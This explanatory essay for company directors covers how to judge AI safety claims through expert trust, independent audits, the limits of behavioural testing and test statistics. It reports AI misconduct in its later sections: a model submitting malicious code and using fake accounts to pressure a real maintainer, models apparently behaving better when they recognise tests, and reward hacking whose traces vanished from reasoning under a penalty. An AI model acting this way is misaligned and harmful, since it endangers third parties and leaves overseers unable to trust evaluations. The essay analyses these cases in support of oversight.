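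*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on their knowledge of AI safety and their views about it. They fell roughly into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a basic concept in AI safety that a director could learn in ten minutes. The concept is that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off.

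The least worried experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with such ideas. This shows that "AI expert" is too broad a category to use when counting how many experts hold a view. Many of these people knew a great deal about building models but had never studied the question they were answering. Collins and Evans likewise argue that scientists in general have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialities. The survey result doesn't show that the worried experts are right, since people who are already worried may read more about safety.

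Anderson advises suspending judgement when a field has no consensus. A citizen can do that, but the four directors have to vote, and a vote to wait is also a decision. Collins and Evans start from this difficulty, since political decisions usually come due before scientists agree. The committee can make its decision easier by asking a narrower question. Specialists who disagree about extinction may still agree that 47% after one week of elicitation is too close to 50%. If they disagree about that too, evidence about the experts will not settle the question, and the directors have to decide how much risk to take without an answer.

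### How much technical knowledge it takes

Anderson sets the entry requirement very low. She assumes a secondary education and the ability to search the web, and asks the layperson to make three judgements about anyone who makes a scientific claim:

- **Expertise.** Her ladder has eight rungs, from laypeople at the bottom, through scientists in other fields and then active researchers in the right one, to the leaders of that field.
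- **Honesty.** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, faked data, selective statistics and misrepresenting opponents.
- **Responsibility.** Warning signs include avoiding peer review, withholding data without a good reason, and repeating claims after others have refuted them without answering the refutation.

The layperson then checks whether the people who pass agree with one another. Anderson tried this on climate change, using only what appeared near the top of a simple web search. She quickly found a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers accepted or assumed that humans were warming the planet, 25% took no position, and none disagreed.

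Experts were easy to judge in climate science, which had decades of public research and a near-unanimous profession. For a new AI model, a web search will mostly turn up the developer's own documents. Some of Anderson's warning signs are also too common among AI developers, who announce results to the press before other specialists have checked them. Developers also withhold details of their tests, sometimes for good reason, since publishing a working attack would help attackers. A director who applied the list strictly might have to distrust everyone in the industry, which would not help her choose between two of them.

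Even using the ladder takes some technical knowledge. A famous inventor of machine learning methods ranks near the top if the field is AI, but much lower if the field is testing models for hacking ability. To rank him, the director has to know which of these fields her question belongs to.

Collins and Evans ask for more technical understanding. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the specialists' work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with specialists without being able to do it. They took the idea from their own field, where sociologists spend long periods among physicists and learn to discuss the physics without running experiments. They later placed this ability on a longer scale, which *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) summarises. The lowest level is "beer-mat knowledge", the sort of fact that fits on a beer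 mat and doesn't enable anyone to do anything. The next levels are knowledge from popular accounts, knowledge from the technical literature, and then interactional expertise. Someone who has read many system cards may still not know which results the specialists take seriously, because people learn that mostly by talking to them.

Few directors will get that far. Collins and Evans admit that even some sociologists whose job was to study certain sciences failed to learn enough about them to do it properly. They also describe referred expertise, which managers of large scientific projects often have. These managers can't do the work they supervise, but they have done similar work elsewhere and know from experience what it involves. A director who once tested aircraft software would bring some of this expertise to the committee. Collins and Evans also think that a group without interactional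 expertise should have a representative who has it. A board could hire an adviser who talks to evaluation specialists every week, although it would then have to judge the adviser.

*On interactional expertise* objects that the category is too loose, because it puts activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators on the same level. A review in *American Scientist* says the scheme makes sense when one speciality is clearly relevant, but less sense when many compete. The second criticism matters more here, because a safety claim about cyberattacks draws on machine learning, computer security and statistics, and no single community of specialists discusses all three.

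The committee seems to need at least more knowledge than a web search provides, but less than it would gain from years among specialists. Anyone can ask an expert, "Did you run your own tests, or did you read the company's?" But a director also has to understand why two laboratories that used the same 200 tasks have not really checked each other's results, and why an expert on biological weapons is not necessarily an expert on hacking. This is a modest amount of knowledge, most of it about how people test models and very little about how the models work inside.

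### Whether non-experts can choose at all

Levy thinks this approach fails in the cases where people most need it. He argues that each of Goldman's checks depends on a question only an expert can answer. Agreement counts only if the experts are independent enough, but scientists rely on one another routinely and for good reasons, and it takes inside knowledge to tell when they do so too much. In a long dispute, each side accuses the other of groupthink, has a professor or prize-winner to present, and can point to the other's financial interests. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts make judgments in fields outside their own. Such experts are unreliable, and a novice who decides between two experts is doing something similar with even less knowledge.

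Levy accepts that people use these checks and are often right to, but he thinks the checks only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, while someone who trusts the wrong institutions will apply the same checks just as carefully and choose the wrong expert.

Grundmann offers a partial reply. He also finds most of the five checks weak, but thinks laypeople can reasonably start by trusting science as an institution, because it selects trained people, makes them compete and rewards criticism. Laypeople can then follow the scientific consensus, and withdraw their trust if they learn the institution has stopped working properly. This approach suits AI safety less well than established sciences, because companies hold much of the evidence internally and experts have not reached a consensus on severe risk.

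A better reply is that Levy's novice has much less power than a board. He is writing about members of the public who hear two professors on the news and can do little more than look them up. The committee can order the engineer to hand over her full report, pay an outside team to run new tasks, and ask both sides to write down what they expect to happen. It can also hire a second expert and keep the first one's results from him until he has finished, so it does not have to judge from a distance whether the two are independent. A board can therefore create some of the second-order evidence that the public lacks. This does not refute Levy, since the directors still need some trust to begin with, if only in the people they hire.

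Levy thinks judging the issue directly is even less promising than judging the experts, so his argument also doesn't support the rival view that decision makers should follow the safety argument themselves.

Track records can also mislead when experts use them to decide whom to follow. Huang, in *Track Records*, built a computer model in which simulated scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin once per round and can see exactly how accurate everyone else's predictions have been. In one version, the scientists rely only on their own tosses. In the other, most of them also take account, to varying degrees, of the colleagues with the best records. This made the group less accurate on average, and it made a scientist's standing a much poorer guide to who was right. In the early rounds some scientists had good records through luck, others moved towards their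 opinions, and the group settled too soon.

Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited 50 rounds before listening to one another. Real experts aren't tossing coins, and the model is more about how scientists influence each other than how outsiders choose between them. But its warning still applies to a young field where someone can become an authority by being right about two or three AI models. Waiting is also difficult in this field, because developers may replace an AI model long before anyone has built up the equivalent of 50 rounds.

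Experts also choose their words with the listener's decision in mind. An engineer who wants the release to go ahead may say "below threshold" and leave out how close the result was, and one who fears the model may describe a mild result as alarming. By the same formula as before, if the engineer would say "below" 95% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, her statement should raise a director's confidence that it is true from 50% to only about 61%. If she would say it whether or not it is true, it should not change the director's confidence at all. Slanting an answer is harder when the question has a definite answer, such as "How many of the failed tasks came close?" rather than "Is it safe?", and harder still when the answer is in writing and colleagues will later read it.

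Deferring to experts also has a drawback, even when they are trustworthy. Willard (1990) argues in *Authority* that public decision makers can't avoid depending on experts, but that deferring to them tends to close off debate. The director who has found a trustworthy specialist may stop asking why the company set the threshold at 50% of those tasks. The answer depends partly on how much risk other people should bear, and the specialist has no special authority on that question.

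Levy would focus on changing the conditions in which people choose which experts to trust. Once people began trading with strangers, he points out, buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation, so societies developed substitutes such as trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules. He wants similar arrangements for knowledge, so that experts who look trustworthy to outsiders are more often trustworthy.

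## The view that independent auditors should do the checking

An independent auditor is a substitute for personal trust of the kind Levy has in mind. Someone who buys shares in a supermarket chain relies on an accounting firm that has examined the company's books and signed an opinion on them, and nobody thinks her careless for not counting the tins in the warehouses herself. On this view, a director should not have to rerun 200 hacking tasks, just as an investor does not have to redo the accounts.

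The view is attractive because an auditor could make up for the committee's lack of knowledge, access and time. She knows how evaluations go wrong, can read records that the company would not publish, and can spend months on them. One audit can also serve many readers, so insurers, customers and officials need not each send in their own specialists. Making companies publish more would not replace an audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the important details are confidential for good reasons, and that it takes an expert to interpret them.

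The six AI companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. However, Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the pledge sets no date for finishing the work.

### What the auditors would check

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed plan for such audits. It has 48 authors, some of whom work for organisations that test AI models and might gain from the plan. They want auditors to verify what a developer says about safety and security, and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

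They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about one model and still give the wrong idea of the company's risks. They call this an abstraction error. An auditor might test the model the committee plans to release while the company's own staff are using a more powerful one with fewer safeguards. Engineers might connect the model to a new tool a week after the audit ends. A model that behaves well in a chat window might behave worse inside a program that lets it work for long periods with other software. And a company with excellent security around its public product may store the model itself carelessly, so a thief could run it without the filters the auditor checked.

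To avoid such errors, auditors need extensive access. At a minimum, they must be able to question the model freely. For stronger conclusions, they need its internal workings, training records, minutes of decisions, interviews with staff, and accounts of how the company used its computers, which would help reveal any undisclosed model. Companies could protect their secrets by having auditors work on the premises or on monitored laptops, much as rival firms let a few outsiders read confidential files before a merger. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditors should count the refusal against it in their conclusions.

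### What a reader may conclude from each level

The plan has four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level means the auditor has better grounds for her conclusion, so a company could receive very strong assurance that its safeguards are poor. The examples in this table are favourable and paraphrase those in the plan.

| Level | Length | What the auditors use | A conclusion it could support | What the reader must still assume |
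|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outside access to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The company told the truth, and more skilful testing would not have brought out more |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals, full safety cases, decision records, staff interviews | The auditors repeated the company's tests with the same results, and it followed its own release rule | The parts nobody sampled resemble the sampled ones, and the company is not deceiving anyone |
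| 3, high | Years | Full access to all models, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has not hidden any major training run | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware itself | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Nobody has found a method of cheating that the designers of the checks failed to foresee |

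A level 1 audit would give the committee only a little more information than its own engineer did, though the auditors would have less stake in the release. Brundage and colleagues expect such an audit to miss abilities that appear only after sophisticated elicitation, and the doubt about the 47% score was that it had missed them too. A level 2 audit would probably have uncovered the jump from 38%, because the auditors would repeat some of the tests and look for cherry-picked results. It could find sloppiness but would be much less likely to find fraud.

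In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and expected level 2 to be ready around mid-2026. They thought the top two levels might become possible in 2027 if investment began soon. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as an early goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

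Those sums are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Time is the harder problem, because not even a level 1 audit fits between Thursday and Monday. The committee would have to hire the auditor long before it had a model to vote on. It would also have to check that the auditor's conclusions still applied, since a change to the model can make them outdated within days. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one stops being true.

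### Six outsiders and a safety case

The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case shows how much outsiders can find with far less access than level 2 would give them. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The six reviewers, whose experience covered safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and evaluations, each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of work for one person. Some had never worked on a safety case before.

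According to DeepMind, to cause severe harm in this way a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, which roughly means knowing what it is and what surroundings it is in. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that the group would not settle too quickly on one opinion. The reviewers then worked out what the case covered and which decision it was meant to support, built their own description of the system, and listed ways it might cause severe harm. Next, they weighed the evidence, looked for counterexamples and wrote three opposing cases. They set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence in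 its favour.

The best counterexamples to DeepMind's argument about oversight required no knowledge of AI. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents nearly all human employees from causing severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. But in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, an error caused new software at the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the harm came from a single change to a sensitive system that ordinary checks failed to stop, without anyone being stealthy. A director with a career in hospital finance could have raised this objection, perhaps sooner than the engineers.

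The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks. The tests only weakly supported the claim that mattered, that the model would lack these abilities in real use.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. They never learned whether the case had informed a real decision or was a research exercise. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, what tools the model would have, or who would supervise it. If DeepMind had a formal analysis of the hazards, they did not see it, and they spent part of their time reconstructing material the company may already have had. They say that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked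 for what was missing.

The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be harsh if the case was only research, and they say its gaps reflect the state of the whole field. The review is good evidence that outsiders can find important faults in a published argument. It cannot show whether DeepMind's unpublished evidence would have resolved those faults, which an auditor with proper access could have found out.

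### What Illinois will require

Illinois is the first American state to make such audits compulsory. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to large frontier developers, with the same revenue and computing power thresholds as in California. A company that misses its yearly audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

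The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains several protections that the Accord lacks. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials that the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. It may forbid the auditor to copy these materials or require the auditor to read them on its premises.

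In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, explain any material deviations, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted version, so directors who ask their company for the full report can learn more than the regulator.

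The audit mainly covers compliance, and much of what the developer must comply with is a safety framework it wrote itself. So, like the Accord's audits, it could miss a threshold that was set too high. The law also doesn't require an audit before each release, so when the four directors vote on Monday, the latest report could be eleven months old and cover models the company has already replaced.

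### What a director still has to ask

An investor can rely on a financial audit without knowing how auditors check a warehouse, because accountants have had a long time to settle what an audit is. A director reading an AI audit can't assume such agreement, so she needs to know how competent the auditors are, what their work covered, what they were able to see, who paid them, and what other ties they have to the company.

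*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators see as much as the developer's own staff who do similar work. A director can simply ask whether the evaluators had this access, and request a list of anything they asked for and did not get.

**Payment** is a harder problem, because a firm that wants the company's business again next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that existing standards give little guidance on securing real independence. The remedies it lists include public or pooled funding, regulators who assign auditors in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an auditor's independence in four steps. The lowest is reviewing one's own work, followed by review by another team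 in the same organisation, then by an outside firm that the audited company pays, and finally by a third party such as a regulator or an insurer. The audits in Illinois will mostly be on the third step. An AI model that checks the work of another model from the same family also gets the lowest grade, in this case because the two may share blind spots.

Other ties also matter. Desai warns about firms that assess controls they helped design. Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that critics have attacked some AI evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. A board that worries about one evaluator's loyalties could hire a second evaluator with different ties.

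Readers outside the company also can't be sure what a published report leaves out. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they fear for their trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, but the same control could keep embarrassing findings private. Directors can avoid the problem by insisting on the full report, which Brundage and colleagues think boards should receive.

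The director also needs to know whether the auditors examined a result or a process. To examine a result, auditors test what the model does, for example by running the hacking tasks again. To examine a process, they check how the company trained and tested the model, who could object, and whether the company followed its own rules. Either kind of audit can give false reassurance, because a good result may hold for only one version of the model, and a company may faithfully follow poor rules.

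Other dangerous industries audit both the product and the organisation that makes it. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, whose safety nobody can judge from the finished product alone. They note that someone can tamper with a model's training data without leaving a visible trace in the final model. The reviewers of DeepMind's case similarly complained that it relied on tests of the model and offered almost nothing about how the organisation worked. If the committee receives an audit of only one, it should ask who has checked the other.

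An audit also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations of frontier models. Of these, 179 met its criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of them (86%) it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response from the company. Companies may have fixed some of the problems without saying so, or without crediting the evaluator. A director can ask the staff what they did about each finding and when, rather than rely on the public record.

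Even a thorough audit would not address the first view's main concern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) surveys the existing proposals and finds that none would check whether the people involved understand the system. An auditor could approve all of a company's documents without discovering that nobody there could explain the safety case.

### Who writes the standards

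An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and AI companies may end up writing it themselves. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating an industry standards body. Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

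Manheim and colleagues argue that industry-led standards and audits lack credibility and undermine better efforts. One worry is that companies will choose tests they expect to pass. Manheim and colleagues also fear that internal audits easily turn into "safety-washing", where a company checks superficially in order to look careful. They cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark for which OpenAI had secret access to the questions and many of the answers. They think such access can make a benchmark worthless even if the company never trains a model on the questions.

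They also object to fixed standards, whoever writes them. Until early 2023, most people assumed that a model that only produced text could not carry out a multi-stage project. Then a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a model to pursue longer plans. No company's internal audit had tested for that risk, because the audits covered only known uses. Krywko likewise finds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

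Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent, independent board that would keep revising the audit standards, like those in accounting and aviation. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Hadfield and Clark want governments to license private regulators to check developers' compliance.

The case against industry standards relies mostly on comparisons with other fields, because there is little experience with AI standards bodies so far. Companies know the technology best, and a weak standard might be better than none, but it could be worse if directors stop asking questions because an audit firm has confirmed that the company meets it.

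### Claims that no test of behaviour can settle

Even a fully independent auditor may be unable to verify some safety claims at present. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. Laws and official frameworks increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks some dangerous property, such as a hidden objective, which is a goal the model has but does not reveal. Evaluations and red-teaming show only what a model does while people are testing it. A model that hides its objective throughout the tests produces the same results as a model that has no hidden objective. So clean results cannot prove that the objective is absent, even when an independent auditor ran the tests.

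Bayes' rule shows how much the meaning of a pass can depend on how often the tests catch a hidden objective. Suppose a director thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has one, and that a model without one always passes. If the tests would catch nine out of ten models with a hidden objective, a pass cuts the chance to about 0.5%. If they would catch only one in twenty, a pass cuts it to about 4.8%. The auditor can report the pass, but she usually can't say which of these figures is closer to the truth, and a second auditor with similar tests wouldn't know either.

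Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim, though the claim may still be true. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, comparing the access to a model that each one's evidence assumed with the access outside evaluators can routinely get. The two did not match throughout in any of the seven frameworks they examined most closely. California's SB 53 was in the worst category, and a Singaporean testing scheme called AI Verify did best. These ratings involve judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 frameworks against the official texts.

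They accept that testing is enough for many purposes. It can measure bias, show how well a model handles specified kinds of difficult input, and prove that a model has an ability. It can often support narrow claims about what a model can't do, but not a promise that the model is incapable of contributing to a catastrophe. The committee's summary mixes these claims. A score of 47% proves that the model can complete 94 of the 200 tasks. It is weaker evidence about what the model could do with better tools, and almost no evidence about whether it has aims of its own.

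They hope auditors will eventually examine a model's internal workings as well. In one experiment they cite, simple statistical readings of a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of its deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. But the researchers needed access that outside auditors rarely get. Seth and Sankarapu propose voluntary trials in which auditors try to reproduce several kinds of internal evidence on secure computers and publish the results even if the attempt fails. They think parts of this would work today on small and medium-sized models, but not yet on the largest.

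One reply is that aviation regulators also rely on tests and safety cases, and flying is very safe. Seth and Sankarapu answer that aircraft fail in fairly well-understood ways, within limits set by physics, and that nobody has established such limits for frontier AI. A second reply, which they consider the strongest, is that internal evidence could be just as misleading, since a reading may be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. They hope that several kinds of evidence will agree, and concede that if the trials fail, laws should require developers to prove less.

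They would also change their minds if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release by testing behaviour alone. Researchers can partly check this now by planting hidden objectives in models and counting how often testers find them. That would give a director a rough value for the missing figure, although objectives that arise by accident might be harder to find. The argument is a convincing reason not to treat a clean test as proof, but it doesn't show that a clean test is worthless.

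A director who accepts this view needs to recognise the claims that nobody can yet establish. If a system card says that a model has no hidden objectives, hiring a better auditor to repeat the tests will not settle the matter, so she has to vote as though the question were still open. She might delay the release until better methods exist, or limit the model's use so that a hidden objective could do little damage, for instance by keeping the model away from important systems and requiring a person to approve its actions. An auditor has a much better chance of checking whether the risk is low as long as those limits hold, which Seth and Sankarapu regard as a different question from theirs.

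## How far a few technical ideas go in reading a safety claim

If a short list of technical ideas could expose most weak safety claims, directors could learn to follow a safety argument in a few afternoons. But if only specialists or a company's internal data can reveal most weaknesses, directors would do better to use that time to choose experts and auditors. Nobody seems to have counted how many weak claims such a list would expose, but trying eight ideas on a single claim gives some sense of it.

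Suppose the four directors have to decide whether to deploy a new AI agent that carries out tasks on customers' computers with little supervision. The company expects customers to give it a million tasks a day. The summary reads: "In 300 tests the model never misbehaved, so it is safe to deploy."

### What 300 clean tests can rule out

A model that misbehaves only rarely can pass 300 tests by luck. If it misbehaves in a share p of tasks and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all 300 is (1 − p)^300. That chance is about 5% for p = 1% and about 22% for p = 0.5%, so a clean record is strong evidence against rates above 1% but much weaker evidence against lower rates. Statisticians call the 1% figure a 95% upper bound. With no failures in n tests, it is roughly 3/n.

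At a million tasks a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. That 1% is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the tests, and the true rate could be zero. But to lower the bound to one failure a day, the company would need about three million tests without a failure.

A real result of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking exercises, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No one was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). To find out how common such behaviour is, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated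 exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never did so in 300 runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in one of its 300 runs (0.3%). The upper bounds on their rates are about 1.0% and 1.6%, which are too close to justify calling the first model clean and the second dangerous. The 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If Opus 5.5 always did the same thing in the same scenario, its runs amount to only 100 independent tests, and its upper bound rises to 3%. The directors should therefore ask how many of their 300 tests were different from one another.

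The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the tests. If each test lasted ten minutes and customers leave the agent working overnight, the clean record is weak evidence of how it will behave in those longer runs. A mismatch between tests and use can also make a model look worse than it would in ordinary use. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests abilities under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters off, so the failure rates it measures may be much higher than ordinary customers would see.

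Even a true rate of 1% understates the risk when somebody keeps trying. If a hostile customer has a 1% chance of making the agent misbehave on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A simple program could make 100 attempts in minutes. Repeating a request helps the attacker less if the safeguards always block it, but then the attacker will change the wording. The directors need the rate per task to judge the risk of accidents, and the chance that a persistent person eventually succeeds to judge the risk of attacks.

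### Whether the model was able to misbehave, or knew it was a test

A model may have a clean record because it couldn't do any damage under the test conditions. Like Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in AISI's simulated exercises. It had 500 runs, which puts the upper bound on its attack rate at 0.6%, even lower than the bound for Opus 5.5. But the reasoning the two models wrote down as they worked suggests that they stopped for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles it had met or expected to meet. OpenAI's more capable models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra delivered an attack in 7% and 32% of their runs, respectively. This is what one would expect if obstacles had prevented GPT-5.5 from attacking, although the models differ in other ways as well.

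Elicitation therefore matters for claims about good behaviour as well as for scores on hacking tasks. Sometimes a test ends too soon. In 153 of its 200 runs, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it can handle, before the exercise was due to end. It delivered an attack in 8% of runs, but Järviniemi and colleagues think the rate of forbidden actions could have been higher in longer tests.

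A director can ask what tools the model had, how long the testers worked on it, and whether they were still finding new abilities when they stopped. She can also look for the answers in the developer's documents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation for hacking and manipulation, and one on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed in them. If another company's report has no such sections, she can ask for the same information.

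Test recognition is harder to deal with than weak elicitation. Mythos 5 delivered an attack in 60% of the simulated exercises, while Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 almost never did. Mythos 5's output mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The newer Anthropic models' output did so much more often, so they may have behaved well because they recognized the test. AISI could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or test recognition explains it.

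A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would have attacked real people. A company could use this explanation to dismiss any bad result, but in the July incident Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them.

The directors should ask how often the model showed signs of suspecting a test, and whether it behaved differently when it did. An answer of "never" would be only mildly reassuring, because the evidence is mostly the model's own written output.

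### What the testers counted

Somebody also had to decide what counted as misbehaviour. In October 2026 Google published an example of how a measure can improve while the behaviour gets worse. The example involves reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good mark without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

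According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the course of training, while hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. A chart of the word counts alone would have looked like a success. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs of hacking, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

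This was a small run and not part of any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacks appeared in the model's reasoning about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused them to disappear in the first run. If the company in the example detects misbehaviour by reading the agent's reasoning, and has trained the agent not to write suspicious things, its claim that the agent never misbehaved may only mean that the agent's reasoning never mentioned misbehaviour.

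AISI found a similar gap when it replayed the July incident with simulated tools. On long tasks, a model condenses its work so far into notes and continues from those. AISI edited Mythos 5's notes to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once about four had been added, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. A company that tested the model only by asking it questions would have seen steady progress, though even with all 16 pieces the model continued the attack in every run. When AISI also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

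**Percentages** need a similar check, because their meaning depends on what they are percentages of. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for answers to factual questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it declined to answer or got partly right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, which many people would misread as getting 59% of all questions wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it second among all models for the number of facts it gets right.

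Two invented models, each answering 100 questions, show how much the choice matters.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong | 24 | 9 |
| Declined to answer | 16 | 81 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 24% | 9% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly ("hallucination rate") | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 29% | 47% |

Model B has a far lower hallucination rate, but nearly half of the answers it gives are wrong. The rate is still useful for showing whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) points out that many other tests reward guessing, so its main score penalises wrong answers but not refusals.

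Even people who write about AI for a living get the definition of hallucination rate wrong. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defined it as wrong answers divided by total answers. It also reported that an older Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 54% of answers right and had a hallucination rate of 88%. A director needs no knowledge of AI to notice that these figures can't both be true under that definition, because they add up to 142%. The Decoder correctly defined the rate as wrong answers divided by all the questions the model didn't get right. By that definition, the model answered about 40% of all the questions wrongly (88% of the remaining 46%).

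Reports of AISI's July incident also give two different rates. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took forbidden actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* gives the rate for all seven models in the exercise, which is 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Both are correct, but a director deciding about Mythos 5 needs the 21% figure.

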